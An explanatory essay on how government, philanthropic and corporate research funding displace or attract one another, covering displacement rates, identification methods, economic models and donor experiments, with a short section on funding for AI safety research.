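# Crowding out between philanthropic, government and private research funding: the economic evidence and its bearing on AI safety

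## What it means for one source of research money to displace another

Crowding out happens when a new grant or budget causes other funders to spend less than they otherwise would have. In the usual example, a government gives a soup kitchen $1,000, and some of the kitchen's private donors give less because they conclude that it needs them less. The same can happen in research, since governments, companies, foundations and individual donors often fund related work and sometimes the same laboratory. A new grant or budget can also cause other funders to spend more, which is called crowding in. For instance, a government award may persuade a foundation that a laboratory is worth backing.

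The terms for crowding out and crowding in vary. GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective global health programmes and recommends them to donors, calls crowding out "fungibility" and crowding in "leverage" in *The fungibility question* (2024). Economists who study research and development (R&D) ask whether public money is a "substitute" for private money or a "complement" to it.

### The displacement rate

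The displacement rate is the amount of other funding lost per new dollar. A rate of 1 means complete crowding out, 0 means no effect, and a negative rate means crowding in. Net new money, the amount total funding gains per new dollar, is one minus the displacement rate. If a new grant of G dollars changes what everyone else gives by ΔO, the displacement rate is −ΔO/G and net new money is 1 + ΔO/G. For example, if a foundation gives a laboratory $10 million and other funders respond by giving it $4 million less, the displacement rate is 0.4 and net new money is 0.6, so the laboratory's total funding rises by $6 million.

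| Displacement rate | What other funders do | Gain in total funding | Net new money per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | give $10 million less | nothing | 0 |
| 0.64 | give $6.4 million less | $3.6 million | 0.36 |
| 0 | give the same as before | $10 million | 1 |
| −0.5 | give $5 million more | $15 million | 1.5 |

The 0.64 comes from *Government support and charitable donations* (2016), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) on whether government support lowers private giving. In experiments, an extra $1 of government support went with an average of $0.64 less in donations. In studies of non-experimental data, it went with an average of $0.06 more, a displacement rate of −0.06. The $10 million would therefore add $3.6 million based on the experimental average, or $10.6 million based on the non-experimental one. Much of the difficulty in this literature is deciding which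 kind of estimate to believe.

A displacement rate can also be a forecast. Before GiveWell pays for seasonal malaria chemoprevention, which gives young children preventive drugs during the months when malaria spreads, it estimates the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay if it did not. It put that chance at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. If the other funder would have covered the whole cost, the expected displacement rates are 0.2 and 0.65. GiveWell rates the programme at around 30 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers in Sokoto and around 11 times in Togo, and says one important reason for the gap is the difference in how likely another funder is to step in. A GiveWell staff member described the percentages as "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell has occasionally checked such guesses by seeing whether programmes it turned down found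 money elsewhere.

### Where the displaced money goes

Whether a grant displaces other funding depends on whether one looks at a single laboratory or the whole field. Suppose a foundation plans to give $10 million to laboratory A and nothing to laboratory B, which works in the same field. A new donor then gives A $10 million. Because A now has what it needs, the foundation gives its $10 million to B instead. Laboratory A receives $10 million with or without the new donor, so the displacement rate at A is 1. The field receives $20 million instead of $10 million, so the displacement rate for the field is 0.

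Recipient-level displacement is the money that the funded organisation loses. Field-level displacement is the money that the whole field loses after funders have reallocated the freed money. Displacement can also be measured across all giving to any cause. How the foundation uses its freed $10 million determines the rate at each level.

| The foundation's use of its freed $10 million | Rate at laboratory A | Rate in the field | Rate in all giving |
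|---|---|---|---|
| gives it all to laboratory B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| gives $4 million to B and $6 million to a malaria charity | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| gives it all to a malaria charity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| never gives it to anyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is less likely for a foundation, which has already set its money aside for charity, than for a private person, who can spend it on a holiday. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Crowding Oot*, relied on this difference. From the tax filings of more than 13,000 Canadian charities, they estimated that each dollar of government grant costs the charity that receives it nearly a dollar of other income. About a third of that lost income would have come from foundations and other charities, and this money would probably reach another charity in the end. Andreoni and Payne therefore estimated that at most two thirds of the recipient's loss was a loss to the charitable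 sector. The true share could be much lower, because the filings don't record what individuals did with the gifts they withheld. In a handbook chapter, *Charitable Giving*, Andreoni and Payne (2013) listed as an open question whether such donors give to another cause or keep the money.

Counting dollars also leaves out what the dollars buy. GiveWell gives the example of a $10 million grant for childhood vaccination in a hypothetical country whose government would otherwise have paid for the vaccines. The government spends the $10 million it saves on something of lower priority. Total spending still rises by $10 million, but the grant has in effect paid for the lower-priority programme. GiveWell therefore estimates how much good the freed money does. In its malaria model, a dollar of freed government money does about 5% as much good as a dollar spent on seasonal chemoprevention, and a dollar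 freed at the Global Fund, a large international funder of work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, does about 14% as much.

The same correction applies to crowding in. In an example from GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018), a programme saves 1,000 lives and draws in $5,000 of government money that would otherwise have saved 250 lives. GiveWell subtracts those 250 lives and divides the programme's cost excluding the government's share, also $5,000, by the remaining 750, which gives $6.66 a life. Money that a grant attracts has nearly always been taken from another use, and a funder who counts all of it as a gain will overstate what the grant achieved.

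### Government, companies and donors

The evidence concerns three pairs of funders, of which government and donors have been studied the longest. Andreoni and Payne single out two policy questions in the history of research on charity: whether government grants crowd out private donations, and how tax incentives affect giving. This pair is unusual because donors also pay the taxes that fund the grant, so they can think of part of it as a gift they have already made.

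Displacement between government and company funding is a different problem, because companies do research in the hope of profit and have no charitable budget to withdraw. In *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, David, Hall and Toole (1999) surveyed 35 years of statistical research on the relationship between the two, at levels from single laboratories to whole countries. They judged the findings mixed and criticized researchers for not making clear what experiment they had in mind.

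The remaining pair is two donors, such as GiveWell and the Global Fund. No tax connects them, and they can ask each other what they plan to do, unlike a government and ten thousand small donors.

All three pairs of funding sources are present in AI safety, the research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a pooled research fund whose backers include foundations and AI companies. The foundation Coefficient Giving is by far the field's biggest funder, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory kept by the grant-making platform Manifund. When a funder of that size gives less to an organisation because someone else has paid, it can completely offset a smaller donor's gift to that organisation. Whether the field also loses depends on where the large funder's money goes instead, and AI safety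 is only one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports. A donor considering a gift to FAR.AI, a research organisation that announced commitments from several funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), has to guess how each of them would react. Some donors try to influence how others react by attaching conditions to their gifts. The July 2026 announcement of a new joint funding round listed $10 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn on condition that other funders matched it. If those funders would have given that money anyway, or if they take it from other AI safety groups, the field gains no more than Tallinn's own $10 million.

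### Why a plain correlation misleads

Checking whether private giving falls in the places and years where government grants rise is a poor way to measure displacement, because one event can change both. In the NBER paper *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, James Andreoni gives the example of a natural disaster, after which the government and private donors both want to give the Red Cross more money. Grants and donations rise together, and a researcher who looks only at the amounts will conclude that the grants attracted the donations.

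A hypothetical example shows how far off this can be. In a quiet year the Red Cross receives $20 million from the government and $50 million from donors. In a hurricane year it receives $60 million from the government and $80 million from donors. Donations rose by $30 million while grants rose by $40 million, which looks like a displacement rate of −0.75. But suppose the hurricane would have led donors to give $110 million if grants had stayed at $20 million, an amount that doesn't appear in the data. Then the extra $40 million in grants reduced donations by $30 million, and the true rate is 0.75.

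Disasters are the most visible common cause of changes in government and private funding, but there are others. Andreoni and Payne point out that donors are also voters, so a public that comes to care about a cause will both donate to it and elect politicians who fund it. A charity with a rising reputation may win more grants and gifts at once. In research, a promising discovery can lead public agencies and companies to raise their budgets in the same year. The opposite error can occur when a government rescues charities whose donations are already falling, because its grants will appear to have caused the decline.

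In the Canadian data, a plain regression gives a displacement rate of 0.01, even when it compares each charity with itself over time. When Andreoni and Payne isolated changes in grants that had little to do with need or popularity, the estimate rose to between 0.83 and 0.98. These higher estimates are imprecise, with standard errors from 0.18 to 0.34. Andreoni and Payne acknowledge that these standard errors may be understated because the political changes they used affected whole provinces rather than individual charities.

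A laboratory experiment avoids the common cause because the researcher decides who receives the outside money. But the setting is artificial, and Julia Bredtmann and Fernanda Martínez Flores, in their IZA World of Labor review *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, doubt how far the results apply outside the laboratory. Researchers who work with real budgets have three main substitutes for a laboratory experiment.

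An instrumental variable is an outside source of variation in funding that researchers use to separate the effect of funding from coincidence. For Canada, Andreoni and Payne used the party and seniority of each province's members of the federal parliament, which affect how much federal money local charities receive but should give donors no direct reason to change their giving. The method fails if the instrument affects donations by some other route, or if it affects grants so weakly that the original bias returns.

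A regression discontinuity compares applicants who scored just above and just below the cutoff for a grant. If a funder ranks a thousand proposals and funds the best two hundred, numbers 200 and 201 are nearly equal in merit, so any later difference in their funding from other sources is probably due to the grant. The comparison is less reliable when programme staff overrule the scores, and its results apply only to applicants near the cutoff.

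A difference-in-differences study compares the change over time in a funded group with the change in an unfunded one. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith did this with more than 5,000 applications that charities made to a UK lottery grant programme between 2002 and 2005, which removed the effect of anything that changed all applicants' incomes alike. The method assumes that winners' and losers' incomes would have followed the same trend without the grants, and IZA World of Labor reports that winning was unrelated to earlier trends in the charities' income.

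Researchers usually use these designs to measure displacement at the recipient, and the reactions of other funders can distort even that. In the earlier example, the foundation moved its $10 million from laboratory A to laboratory B. If a researcher used B as the unfunded comparison for A, the $10 million fall in A's foundation income and the $10 million rise in B's would add up to a $20 million difference. For a $10 million grant, that is a displacement rate of 2, even though the field lost nothing. Measuring the rate for the field requires totals for whole fields or countries, but common causes are harder to remove from those totals because growing enthusiasm for a subject affects everyone in it at once.

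## Why a grant might drive other money away or bring it in: the models

A hurricane or a wave of enthusiasm can raise grants and gifts together, so economists can't infer donors' reactions from the totals alone. They also build models, in which they assume what donors, charities, governments or companies want and calculate how each would respond to a grant. The oldest of these models predicts complete crowding out. Most later models drop one of its assumptions and predict a lower displacement rate, or crowding in.

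### Donors who care only about the charity's budget

Suppose two donors, A and B, have $100 each. Each cares about the money left to spend on themselves and about the total budget of one charity, and neither minds who pays for that budget. Economists write such preferences as a utility function, a formula that scores how well off a person is. Here it is

ln(own spending) + ln(charity's budget)

where the natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra dollar count for less than the one before. Giving one more dollar costs a donor 1/(own spending) in utility and brings 1/(charity's budget), so a donor keeps giving until the two amounts are equal. If each gives $33.33, each keeps $66.67 and the charity has $66.67. Neither donor can now do better by changing their own gift while the other's stays the same, a situation that economists call a Nash equilibrium.

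Now the government taxes each donor $10 and grants the $20 to the charity. Each donor has $90 left, cuts their gift to $23.33 and again keeps $66.67. The charity receives $46.67 from the donors and $20 from the government, the same $66.67 total as before, so the displacement rate is 1.

The result doesn't depend on the logarithms. A donor's options depend on the sum of their after-tax wealth and what everyone else gives to the charity. For donor A that sum was $100 + $33.33 before the tax and is $90 + $23.33 + $20 after it, which is $133.33 both times. In general, suppose the tax takes t dollars from one donor, and the other donors each cut their gifts by the tax they paid. The money reaching the charity from everyone else, including the government, then rises by t. This offsets the donor's tax, so the donor faces the same choices as before and makes the same one, by giving t less. The same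 reasoning applies to every donor, so each donor's cut is the best response to the others' cuts.

Economists call this result neutrality. Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, derived it for government transfers to causes that private donors already support. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that moving income from one giver to another leaves the total unchanged, even if the givers have different tastes. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that neutrality holds for small redistributions among givers, but that larger ones change who gives and therefore the total. The example shows both cases.

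| Grant, and who pays for it | Gifts of A and B | Charity's budget | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $33.33 and $33.33 | $66.67 | |
| $20, from a tax of $10 on each | $23.33 and $23.33 | $66.67 | 1 |
| $20, from a tax on A alone | $13.33 and $33.33 | $66.67 | 1 |
| $40, from a tax on A alone | $0 and $30 | $70 | 0.92 |
| $100, from a tax of $50 on each | $0 and $0 | $100 | 0.67 |
| $20, from outsiders | $26.67 and $26.67 | $73.33 | 0.67 |

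If the government taxes donor A $40, more than the $33.33 A was giving, A can't cut their gift by the full amount of the tax, so the charity gains a little. Warr (1982) concluded that a government achieves no net transfer until it has driven private gifts to zero. Doing so may still be right. If the government takes $50 from each donor, the charity has $100 and each donor keeps $50. Both prefer this to the voluntary outcome, in which each gave too little because they ignored the benefit of their gift to the other.

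The proof in Warr (1983) covers a single public good, meaning something that benefits everyone who cares about it, whoever paid for it. It doesn't extend directly to donors who support two or more separate public goods, as many research funders do.

### Outside money and rich donors

The last row of the table applies when A and B haven't paid for the grant. Somebody else has bought them $20 of what they want, which in effect makes them $20 richer. They spend only part of that on themselves, so their gifts fall by $13.33 instead of $20.

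For a single donor the arithmetic gives a simple rule. Let W be the donor's wealth and O the money that everyone else gives the charity, and suppose that the donor wants the charity's budget to equal a share a of the two together. The donor's own gift is whatever is still missing:

gift = a(W + O) − O = aW − (1 − a)O

Each extra dollar from others therefore lowers the gift by 1 − a, the displacement rate. In the example a is one half, but when a rich donor gives to one small organisation, a is tiny. A foundation with $10 billion that wants a laboratory to have 0.2% of the total gives it $20 million if nobody else does. When a new donor gives the laboratory $10 million, the foundation's target rises to $20.02 million, so it gives $10.02 million, a cut of $9.98 million. The displacement rate is 0.998, and the laboratory is $20,000 better off. But the foundation can't cut more than it was giving,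 so if the new donor gives $30 million, the foundation withdraws its whole $20 million and the laboratory still gains $10 million.

The crowding-out rate rises with the number of donors, because each donor reacts to the grant and then to the other donors' reactions. With n identical donors who all give, the rate for a grant funded with outside money is n(1 − a) / [a + n(1 − a)]. If a is one half, the rate is 0.5 for one donor, 0.67 for two, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred.

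Taxpayers who don't give to the charity also count as outsiders. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the neutrality literature, stress that the theorem covers only redistribution among people who give both before and after it. It doesn't cover most government grants, because many of the people who pay for them have never given to the recipient. In the example, if the government raises half of a $20 grant from A and B and half from people who don't give, the displacement rate is 0.83, compared with 1 when donors pay the whole tax and 0.67 when all the money comes from outside.

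Such a grant can be worthwhile even if its displacement rate is high. Suppose there are twenty other taxpayers with $60 each and the same preferences as A and B. They give nothing, because the charity's budget already exceeds what each of them spends on themselves. The government taxes each of them $1 and grants the charity the $20. A and B together cut their giving by $13.33, but the charity's budget still rises from $66.67 to $73.33, and each of the twenty is better off despite the tax. Faias and colleagues credit Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler with the general result that a transfer from non-givers to givers can benefit everyone.

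### Donors who enjoy giving

The neutrality model fits badly with the number of people who give. If a hundred people have $100 each, it predicts that each gives 99 cents, for a total of $99, and that a person with $98 gives nothing. Andreoni and Payne count among its absurd conclusions that only a sliver of the population would give to charity. Individuals in the United States have given around 2% of their disposable income for decades.

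Andreoni (1989), in *Giving with Impure Altruism*, dropped the assumption that donors don't mind who pays. His donors also get a warm glow, a satisfaction from giving itself apart from what the charity achieves, so the donor's own gift enters the utility function as a third item. Because a grant can replace a donor's money but not this satisfaction, Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, concluded that crowding out will be incomplete.

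Displacement is lower if A and B also value their own gifts, which adds ½ ln(own gift) to each one's utility. Without a grant, each now gives $50 and the charity has $100. If the government taxes each $10 and grants the charity $20, each gift falls to $42.76 and the charity's budget rises to $105.52. The displacement rate is 0.72, compared with 1 under neutrality. If the $20 comes from outsiders, the rate is 0.23, compared with 0.67 for pure altruists.

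With warm-glow donors, having more of them reduces displacement instead of increasing it. An outside grant displaces about one cent on the dollar when there are a hundred warm-glow donors, compared with 99 cents when there are a hundred purely altruistic ones. When there are many donors, the charity's budget is so large relative to one person's gift that a grant hardly changes what another dollar would achieve, so how much each person gives depends on the pleasure of giving. Andreoni and Payne cite a limit result of this kind by David Ribar and Mark Wilhelm. Theory alone can't settle whether a large donor base protects a charity from displacement, because that depends on why the donors give.

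Warm glow is also a label for several motives that nobody has fully separated. Andreoni and Payne call it something of a black box and say that its slightly pejorative name is deliberate. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, in *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, point out that donors may ignore a grant out of habit, guilt or a sense of duty, or to impress somebody. They add that most donors know very little about the government money their charities receive. A donor who never hears of a grant won't react to it, whatever their motives, so a low displacement rate in real data is weak evidence of warm glow. Large foundations usually know who else is paying, and one that gives to get a laboratory funded seems to be motivated much less by warm glow than a person answering an appeal, although this is a guess.

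### Charities that stop asking

A grant can displace donations even if donors ignore it, because the charity may cut its own fundraising. In his NBER paper, Andreoni observes that most charities set a yearly funding goal and, roughly speaking, stop raising money once they reach it, even if another dollar spent on fundraising would bring in more than a dollar. Charity watchdogs encourage this by judging charities on the share of donations they spend on fundraising.

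Suppose a charity aims for $10 million a year and wins a $4 million government grant. It now needs only $6 million in gifts, so it cancels its gala and half its mailings, and gifts fall by $4 million. The displacement rate is 1, though no donor decided to give less because of the grant. If the charity used to spend 20 cents to raise a dollar, cutting back its fundraising saves $800,000 that it can spend on its programmes, so the fall in gifts overstates the loss to those programmes.

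Andreoni and Payne also describe a model by Alvaro Name-Correa and Huseyin Yildirim in which the charity approaches only donors whose gifts exceed the cost of asking. A grant makes purely altruistic donors less willing to give, so the charity finds fewer of them worth approaching. Donations fall both because donors are less willing to give and because the charity asks fewer of them. A funder can make a grant conditional on continued fundraising, but it can't tell the charity's donors to keep giving. In their own studies of charities' accounts, Andreoni and Payne traced most of the lost gifts to reduced fundraising.

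### Gifts that bring in other gifts

In the basic model, a donor who can commit first has a reason to give nothing. If A gives g, B's best reply is to give (100 − g)/2. The charity then receives (100 + g)/2, so each dollar from A adds only 50 cents. A does best by committing to give nothing, which leaves the charity with $50 from B instead of the $66.67 it would receive if both donors chose at the same time. Two foundations that each hope the other will pay are in this position, and the one that can more credibly refuse has the advantage.

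Yet fundraisers do the reverse, collecting about a third of a campaign's goal from a few large donors before they announce the campaign to the public. Economists have two main explanations for why a lead gift, a large gift announced first, might bring in other money.

In Andreoni's 1998 model, a grant can bring in other money because projects have fixed costs. Suppose a new laboratory building costs $1 million, half a building is worth nothing, and ten donors would each pay up to $150,000 for it. Together they could afford it, but if each expects the others to give nothing, nobody gives, because $150,000 alone achieves nothing. A lead gift of $900,000 prevents this, because a single donor can now complete the building for $100,000. If the ten then give $600,000 between them for the building and its equipment, the displacement rate is −0.67. The lead gift needn't cover the whole fixed cost,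 but it must leave a gap that the others would want to fill.

The same gift could also displace money. If the ten donors would have coordinated anyway, through a fundraiser or by talking to each other, the lead gift pays for something they would have funded themselves. Andreoni therefore writes that a government seed grant can either bring in or displace other money, depending on the scale of the investment. Fixed costs matter most for buildings, equipment and new organisations, so they are a poor reason to expect crowding in when a grant covers an established charity's running costs.

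In the other explanation, donors learn about a charity's quality from the first gift. Lise Vesterlund and Andreoni each modelled a donor who knows more about that quality than the others do. This donor can't just vouch for the charity, because anyone who wants it to receive more money has a reason to exaggerate. The lead gift has to be so large that the donor would make it only if the charity were good. *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (Heutel 2009) applies the idea to governments and private donors, either of which may learn from the other's decision.

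How much donors learn from a grant depends on how well the funder chooses and on what they already believed. Suppose donors think a laboratory has a 50% chance of being competent, and they give only when that chance is above 60%. A public agency funds 80% of competent applicants and 20% of the others. If the laboratory wins a grant, the donors' estimate rises to 80%, so they give. If the agency had awarded grants for political reasons, competent and incompetent applicants would win equally often and the estimate would stay at 50%. If donors had already put the chance at 95%, they would learn almost nothing from the award, and only their usual reasons for giving less would remain. The model therefore implies crowding in mainly for young or obscure organisations. A grant can also make donors think less of an organisation. De Wit and colleagues suggest that donors may see money from a business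 as a sign of corporate influence and withdraw.

Matching offers can work much like lead gifts. A match lowers the price of giving, since the charity receives two dollars for each dollar the donor gives, and Warr (1982) identified changing donors' marginal incentives as a way around neutrality. But most matches have a limit. If a philanthropist matches the first $100,000 and donors are going to give $300,000, an extra dollar from any one donor brings in no more matching money. Andreoni and Payne note that the match is then equivalent to a plain grant, which may reduce giving in the usual way.

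### Governments that cut their own budgets

Private money can also displace public money, and Heutel modelled both directions. De Wit and colleagues cite work on American universities that attributes cuts in public funding to politicians' interest in moving tax money to purposes that win votes.

A government with a fixed budget can take money away from a service that donors support even without such motives. Jaag (2026), in *Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy*, analysed a budget authority that divides its money among several services and adjusts the split whenever gifts arrive. In his numerical example, with the units taken as millions of dollars, the authority has $30 million and values three uses equally: two services with private donors, here a clinic and a library, and everything else. It spends $10 million on each. Donors then give the clinic $5 million and the library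 $1 million, and the authority rearranges its own spending until each use has $12 million of the combined $36 million.

| | Before the gifts | After, if the authority decides freely | After, if it must keep its own spending on both services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic (gift of $5 million) | $10 million | $12 million | $15 million |
| Library (gift of $1 million) | $10 million | $12 million | $11 million |
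| Everything else | $10 million | $12 million | $10 million |

The authority cuts its own spending on the clinic from $10 million to $7 million, so the clinic gains $2 million from a $5 million gift. The library also gains $2 million, from a $1 million gift, because some of the money freed at the clinic goes there. The library's gift alone would have raised its budget by only a third of a million dollars, but anyone who looked only at the library would conclude that its donor had attracted public money. The authority is in the same position as the single donor who wants a charity to have a share *a* of the total. Here *a* is one third, so each dollar given to a service displaces 67 cents of the authority's spending on it. For a service that takes 1% of the budget, each dollar would displace 99 cents.

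Governments sometimes promise not to do this. Jaag cites a 2026 British strategy under which philanthropy should complement public money, and an American law that requires certain federal education funds to supplement other money without replacing it. The last column of the table shows what happens when such a rule applies in full to both services. Neither loses any public money, but the library ends up with $11 million instead of the $12 million it would have had without the rule, because it no longer shares in the clinic's gift. Jaag proves that if the highest floor a rule can set for a service is below what the service would get from free reallocation, every rule in the class he considers that has any effect leaves the service worse off than free reallocation would. If the library's donor had given $4 million, a rule could have protected both services.

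The model assumes that the total budget is fixed, that donors give the same amount under any rule, and that the authority sets its initial spending without anticipating the gifts. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a ministry that expects a donation next year can set a lower budget this year and still technically keep its promise.

### Companies that choose among research projects

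A company decides which projects to carry out by comparing their expected returns with its cost of capital, the yearly return it must pay to the people who finance it. Suppose a company's cost of capital is 12%, and it has five possible projects that cost $10 million each, with expected returns of 30%, 22%, 16%, 11% and 7% a year. It carries out the first three and spends $30 million. Public money can affect that decision in five ways.

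**Paying for what the company would have done.** If the government pays for the 22% project, the company saves $10 million. The next project on the list returns 11%, which is still too little, so the company keeps the money and the displacement rate is 1. If the government pays for the 7% project, the company changes nothing and the rate is 0. If the government pays half the cost of the 11% project, the company earns 22% on its own $5 million, so it goes ahead and the rate is −1. Officials rarely know which projects fall just short of the company's required return, while the company does and has every reason to apply with its best project.

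**Easing a shortage of cash.** Suppose the same company has only $20 million, and lenders want 20% interest because they find research hard to judge. The company does its two best projects and drops the third, which returns 16%. A $10 million grant for either of the first two frees cash for the third, so the company's own spending stays at $20 million and total research rises by the full grant. The grant may also reassure lenders, as it does donors. If $2 million from a respected agency persuades a bank to lend at 14%, the company borrows the remaining $8 million for the third project, and the displacement rate is −4.

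**Knowledge spillovers.** Public research can make private projects more profitable. If a $40 million university programme produces a method that raises the return on the 11% project to 14%, the company adds $10 million of its own, a displacement rate of −0.25. The gain may take years to appear and may go to companies that had no contact with the programme.

**Rivalry.** Public money can also lower private returns. If a subsidised competitor is likely to reach the market first, or a public laboratory is about to publish the same result for anyone to use, the return on the 16% project may fall to 9%, and the company drops it. A study that looked only at the subsidised competitor would miss this loss.

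**Higher pay for scientists.** New scientists take years to train, so a sudden rise in public research spending partly bids up the pay of existing ones. Suppose pay rises by 10% and makes up 70% of research costs, so that each project's cost rises from $10 million to $10.7 million. The company's three projects still return more than 12%, so it continues them and spends $32.1 million. Its higher spending looks like crowding in, although it is doing the same research as before. If a project had returned only 12.5% before the pay rise, its return would now be below 12%, and the company would drop it and spend less. Dollars are therefore a worse measure of displacement for research than for most other things, because a larger budget may buy the same hours of work.

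Huang, Lai and Peretto (2025), in *Public R&D, private R&D and growth*, model an economy in which growth comes from companies' innovations. In their model, public R&D crowds out private R&D but also benefits companies through its stock of knowledge and interaction between research personnel, so public and private R&D can move in opposite directions in the short run. In the long run, companies enter or leave the market until the crowding-out effect disappears. Only the benefits remain, so public and private R&D move together.

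Huang and colleagues then fitted the model to the United States and halved public R&D, to mimic the decline between 1964 and 2021. Long-run growth in income per person fell from 2% to 1.44% a year, so income would take about 48 years to double instead of 35. The size of this simulated effect depends on how strong they assumed the benefits to be. The difference in timing is easier to apply to other settings. A study that follows companies for two or three years after a rise in public spending may find crowding out where one that follows them for twenty would find crowding in, and both could be right.

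### What each mechanism implies

| Mechanism | Predicted effect on other funders' money | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Purely altruistic donors, taxed to pay for the grant | complete crowding out (rate of 1) | one charity; donors know of the grant and still give after it |
| Purely altruistic donors, grant from outsiders or non-givers | crowding out (rate of 1 − a for one donor, higher with more) | donors still give after the grant |
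| Warm glow | partial crowding out, near zero with many donors | donors value their own gift for its own sake |
| Charity cuts its fundraising | crowding out, up to a rate of 1 | the charity stops at a target |
| Lead gift covers fixed costs | crowding in | no single donor would cover the cost, and donors would not have coordinated anyway |
| Grant as a sign of quality | crowding in | the funder chooses well and other donors know little about the recipient |
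| Government moves its own money elsewhere | crowding out at the recipient (rate of 1 − a) | fixed total budget and no enforceable spending floor |
| Public money pays for a company's existing project | complete crowding out | the project's return already exceeds the cost of capital |
| Public money eases a cash shortage | none, or crowding in | the company has profitable projects it cannot finance |
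| Knowledge spillovers | crowding in, often delayed | public results raise returns on projects just below the line |
| Rivalry | crowding out, often at other companies | public or subsidised research competes for the same profits |
| Dearer scientists | less private research, though private spending may rise or fall | the supply of scientists grows slowly |

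## Experiments with donors, in the laboratory and in real appeals

The models differ mainly in what they assume donors want, which economists can test by observing how people give. In the usual laboratory experiment, some subjects divide a sum between themselves and something that benefits others, such as a group fund or a charity. Other subjects make the same choice after the experimenter has moved part of their money to the fund or charity. Pure altruism predicts a displacement rate of 1, and warm glow predicts a lower rate.

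### Players who share a group fund

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, put 108 economics undergraduates into groups of three. Each player received seven tokens a round and decided how many to put into a group investment. A printed table showed a player's earnings for every combination of their own investment and their partners'. Each player earned 61 cents if all three invested three tokens, and $1.09 if all three invested six. But a player whose partners had each invested six could earn $2.10 by investing nothing, so a group of selfish players wouldn't stay at six. The only Nash equilibrium was three tokens each.

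In some groups, every player had to invest at least two tokens, which represented a tax that the government spends on the public good. The equilibrium was still three tokens, so players who cared only about their earnings would voluntarily add one token instead of three, a displacement rate of 1.

Untaxed players invested 2.78 tokens on average, while taxed players invested 3.35, of which two were compulsory and 1.35 voluntary. The two-token tax therefore reduced voluntary investment by 1.43 tokens, a displacement rate of 0.715. Players changed partners every four rounds, and the rate was 0.84 in the last round before each change, when they could no longer influence their partners' later choices. Andreoni acknowledged that the tax might only have slowed the players' progress towards the equilibrium.

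He also checked whether the payoff table's layout had caused the difference, since the taxed players' table was smaller. One group of 18 saw the original table with the two lowest choices blanked out. Another saw the taxed players' table with extra rows and columns that no sensible player would use. The two groups invested 3.35 and 3.50 tokens, close to the other taxed players, so the layout probably mattered little.

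The taxed players cooperated more, investing four or more tokens in 39% of their choices, compared with 26% for the untaxed. The tax guarantees that a player's partners will invest at least two tokens. Andreoni took the result as broadly consistent with warm glow, because people may enjoy giving more when others can't take full advantage of them. But he credited the economist Vernon Smith with an explanation that doesn't require warm glow, which is that players may want the higher earnings that come from cooperating but hold back for fear of being the only one who does.

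Bolton and Katok (1998), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, raised two objections to this design. The first is that players who would have invested less than the two-token tax can't offset all of it, so the total rises even if everyone offsets as much as they can. In the untaxed groups, 9% of choices were zero tokens and 7% were one token. If the taxed players had offset all they could, their voluntary investment would have fallen by about 1.75 tokens instead of two. The actual fall of 1.43 tokens was 82% of that, which is closer to the neutrality model's prediction than the 71.5% measured against the full tax.

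The second objection is that students may care what their partners earn. Bolton and Katok gave an example of purely altruistic preferences under which all players voluntarily giving three tokens is an equilibrium, as is all giving four or all giving five, with or without the tax. Players with those preferences could produce any displacement rate from −1 to 1, depending on which equilibrium each group reached.

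Later versions of the token game mostly found more crowding out than Andreoni did. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous*, repeated his conditions and found almost complete crowding out. Chan, Godby, Mestelman and colleagues (2002), in *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, used two sizes of tax and changed the groups every round. They ruled out complete crowding out in the comparison closest to Andreoni's, but couldn't in the other two.

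### Dividing money with a stranger or a charity

Bolton and Katok avoided both problems by having each donor decide alone how to divide money with an anonymous fellow student who had no say, a set-up economists call a dictator game. In one version, the donor started with $18 and the recipient with $2. In the other, they started with $15 and $5, as if someone had taken $3 from the donor and given it to the recipient. Forty-two donors faced the first version and 73 the second.

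A donor who wants an even split gives $8 in the first version and $5 in the second, leaving both people with $10 each time. An even split was the most common choice among those who gave anything, so many donors offset the whole $3. The other donors offset less on average, and the overall displacement rate was 0.737.

The evidence that crowding out was incomplete is weak. Bolton and Katok ran two slightly different sessions with the $15 and $5 amounts. They couldn't reject complete crowding out using only the first session, with 46 donors (p = 0.11), but could when they pooled both (p = 0.045).

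Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005), in a paper also called *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, kept the same starting amounts but replaced the fellow student with a charity that each subject chose from a list. Some subjects learned only how much they and the charity had to start with. Others learned that the experimenters had taxed their $20 and given the proceeds to their chosen charity. The payoffs were identical, but the displacement rate was close to 0 with the first description and close to 1 with the second.

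Neither of the simple theories of giving can explain this gap. Pure altruism implies a rate of 1 under both descriptions, and warm glow implies a lower rate that is also the same under both. Subjects seem to have counted the tax as a gift they had already made, but treated the charity's $5 as someone else's money when nobody mentioned a tax. Ordinary taxpayers may be more like the subjects who weren't told about a tax, because an income tax bill doesn't list the charities it funds. De Wit and colleagues include the visible tax and the small number of other donors among the conditions that make displacement stronger in laboratories than elsewhere.

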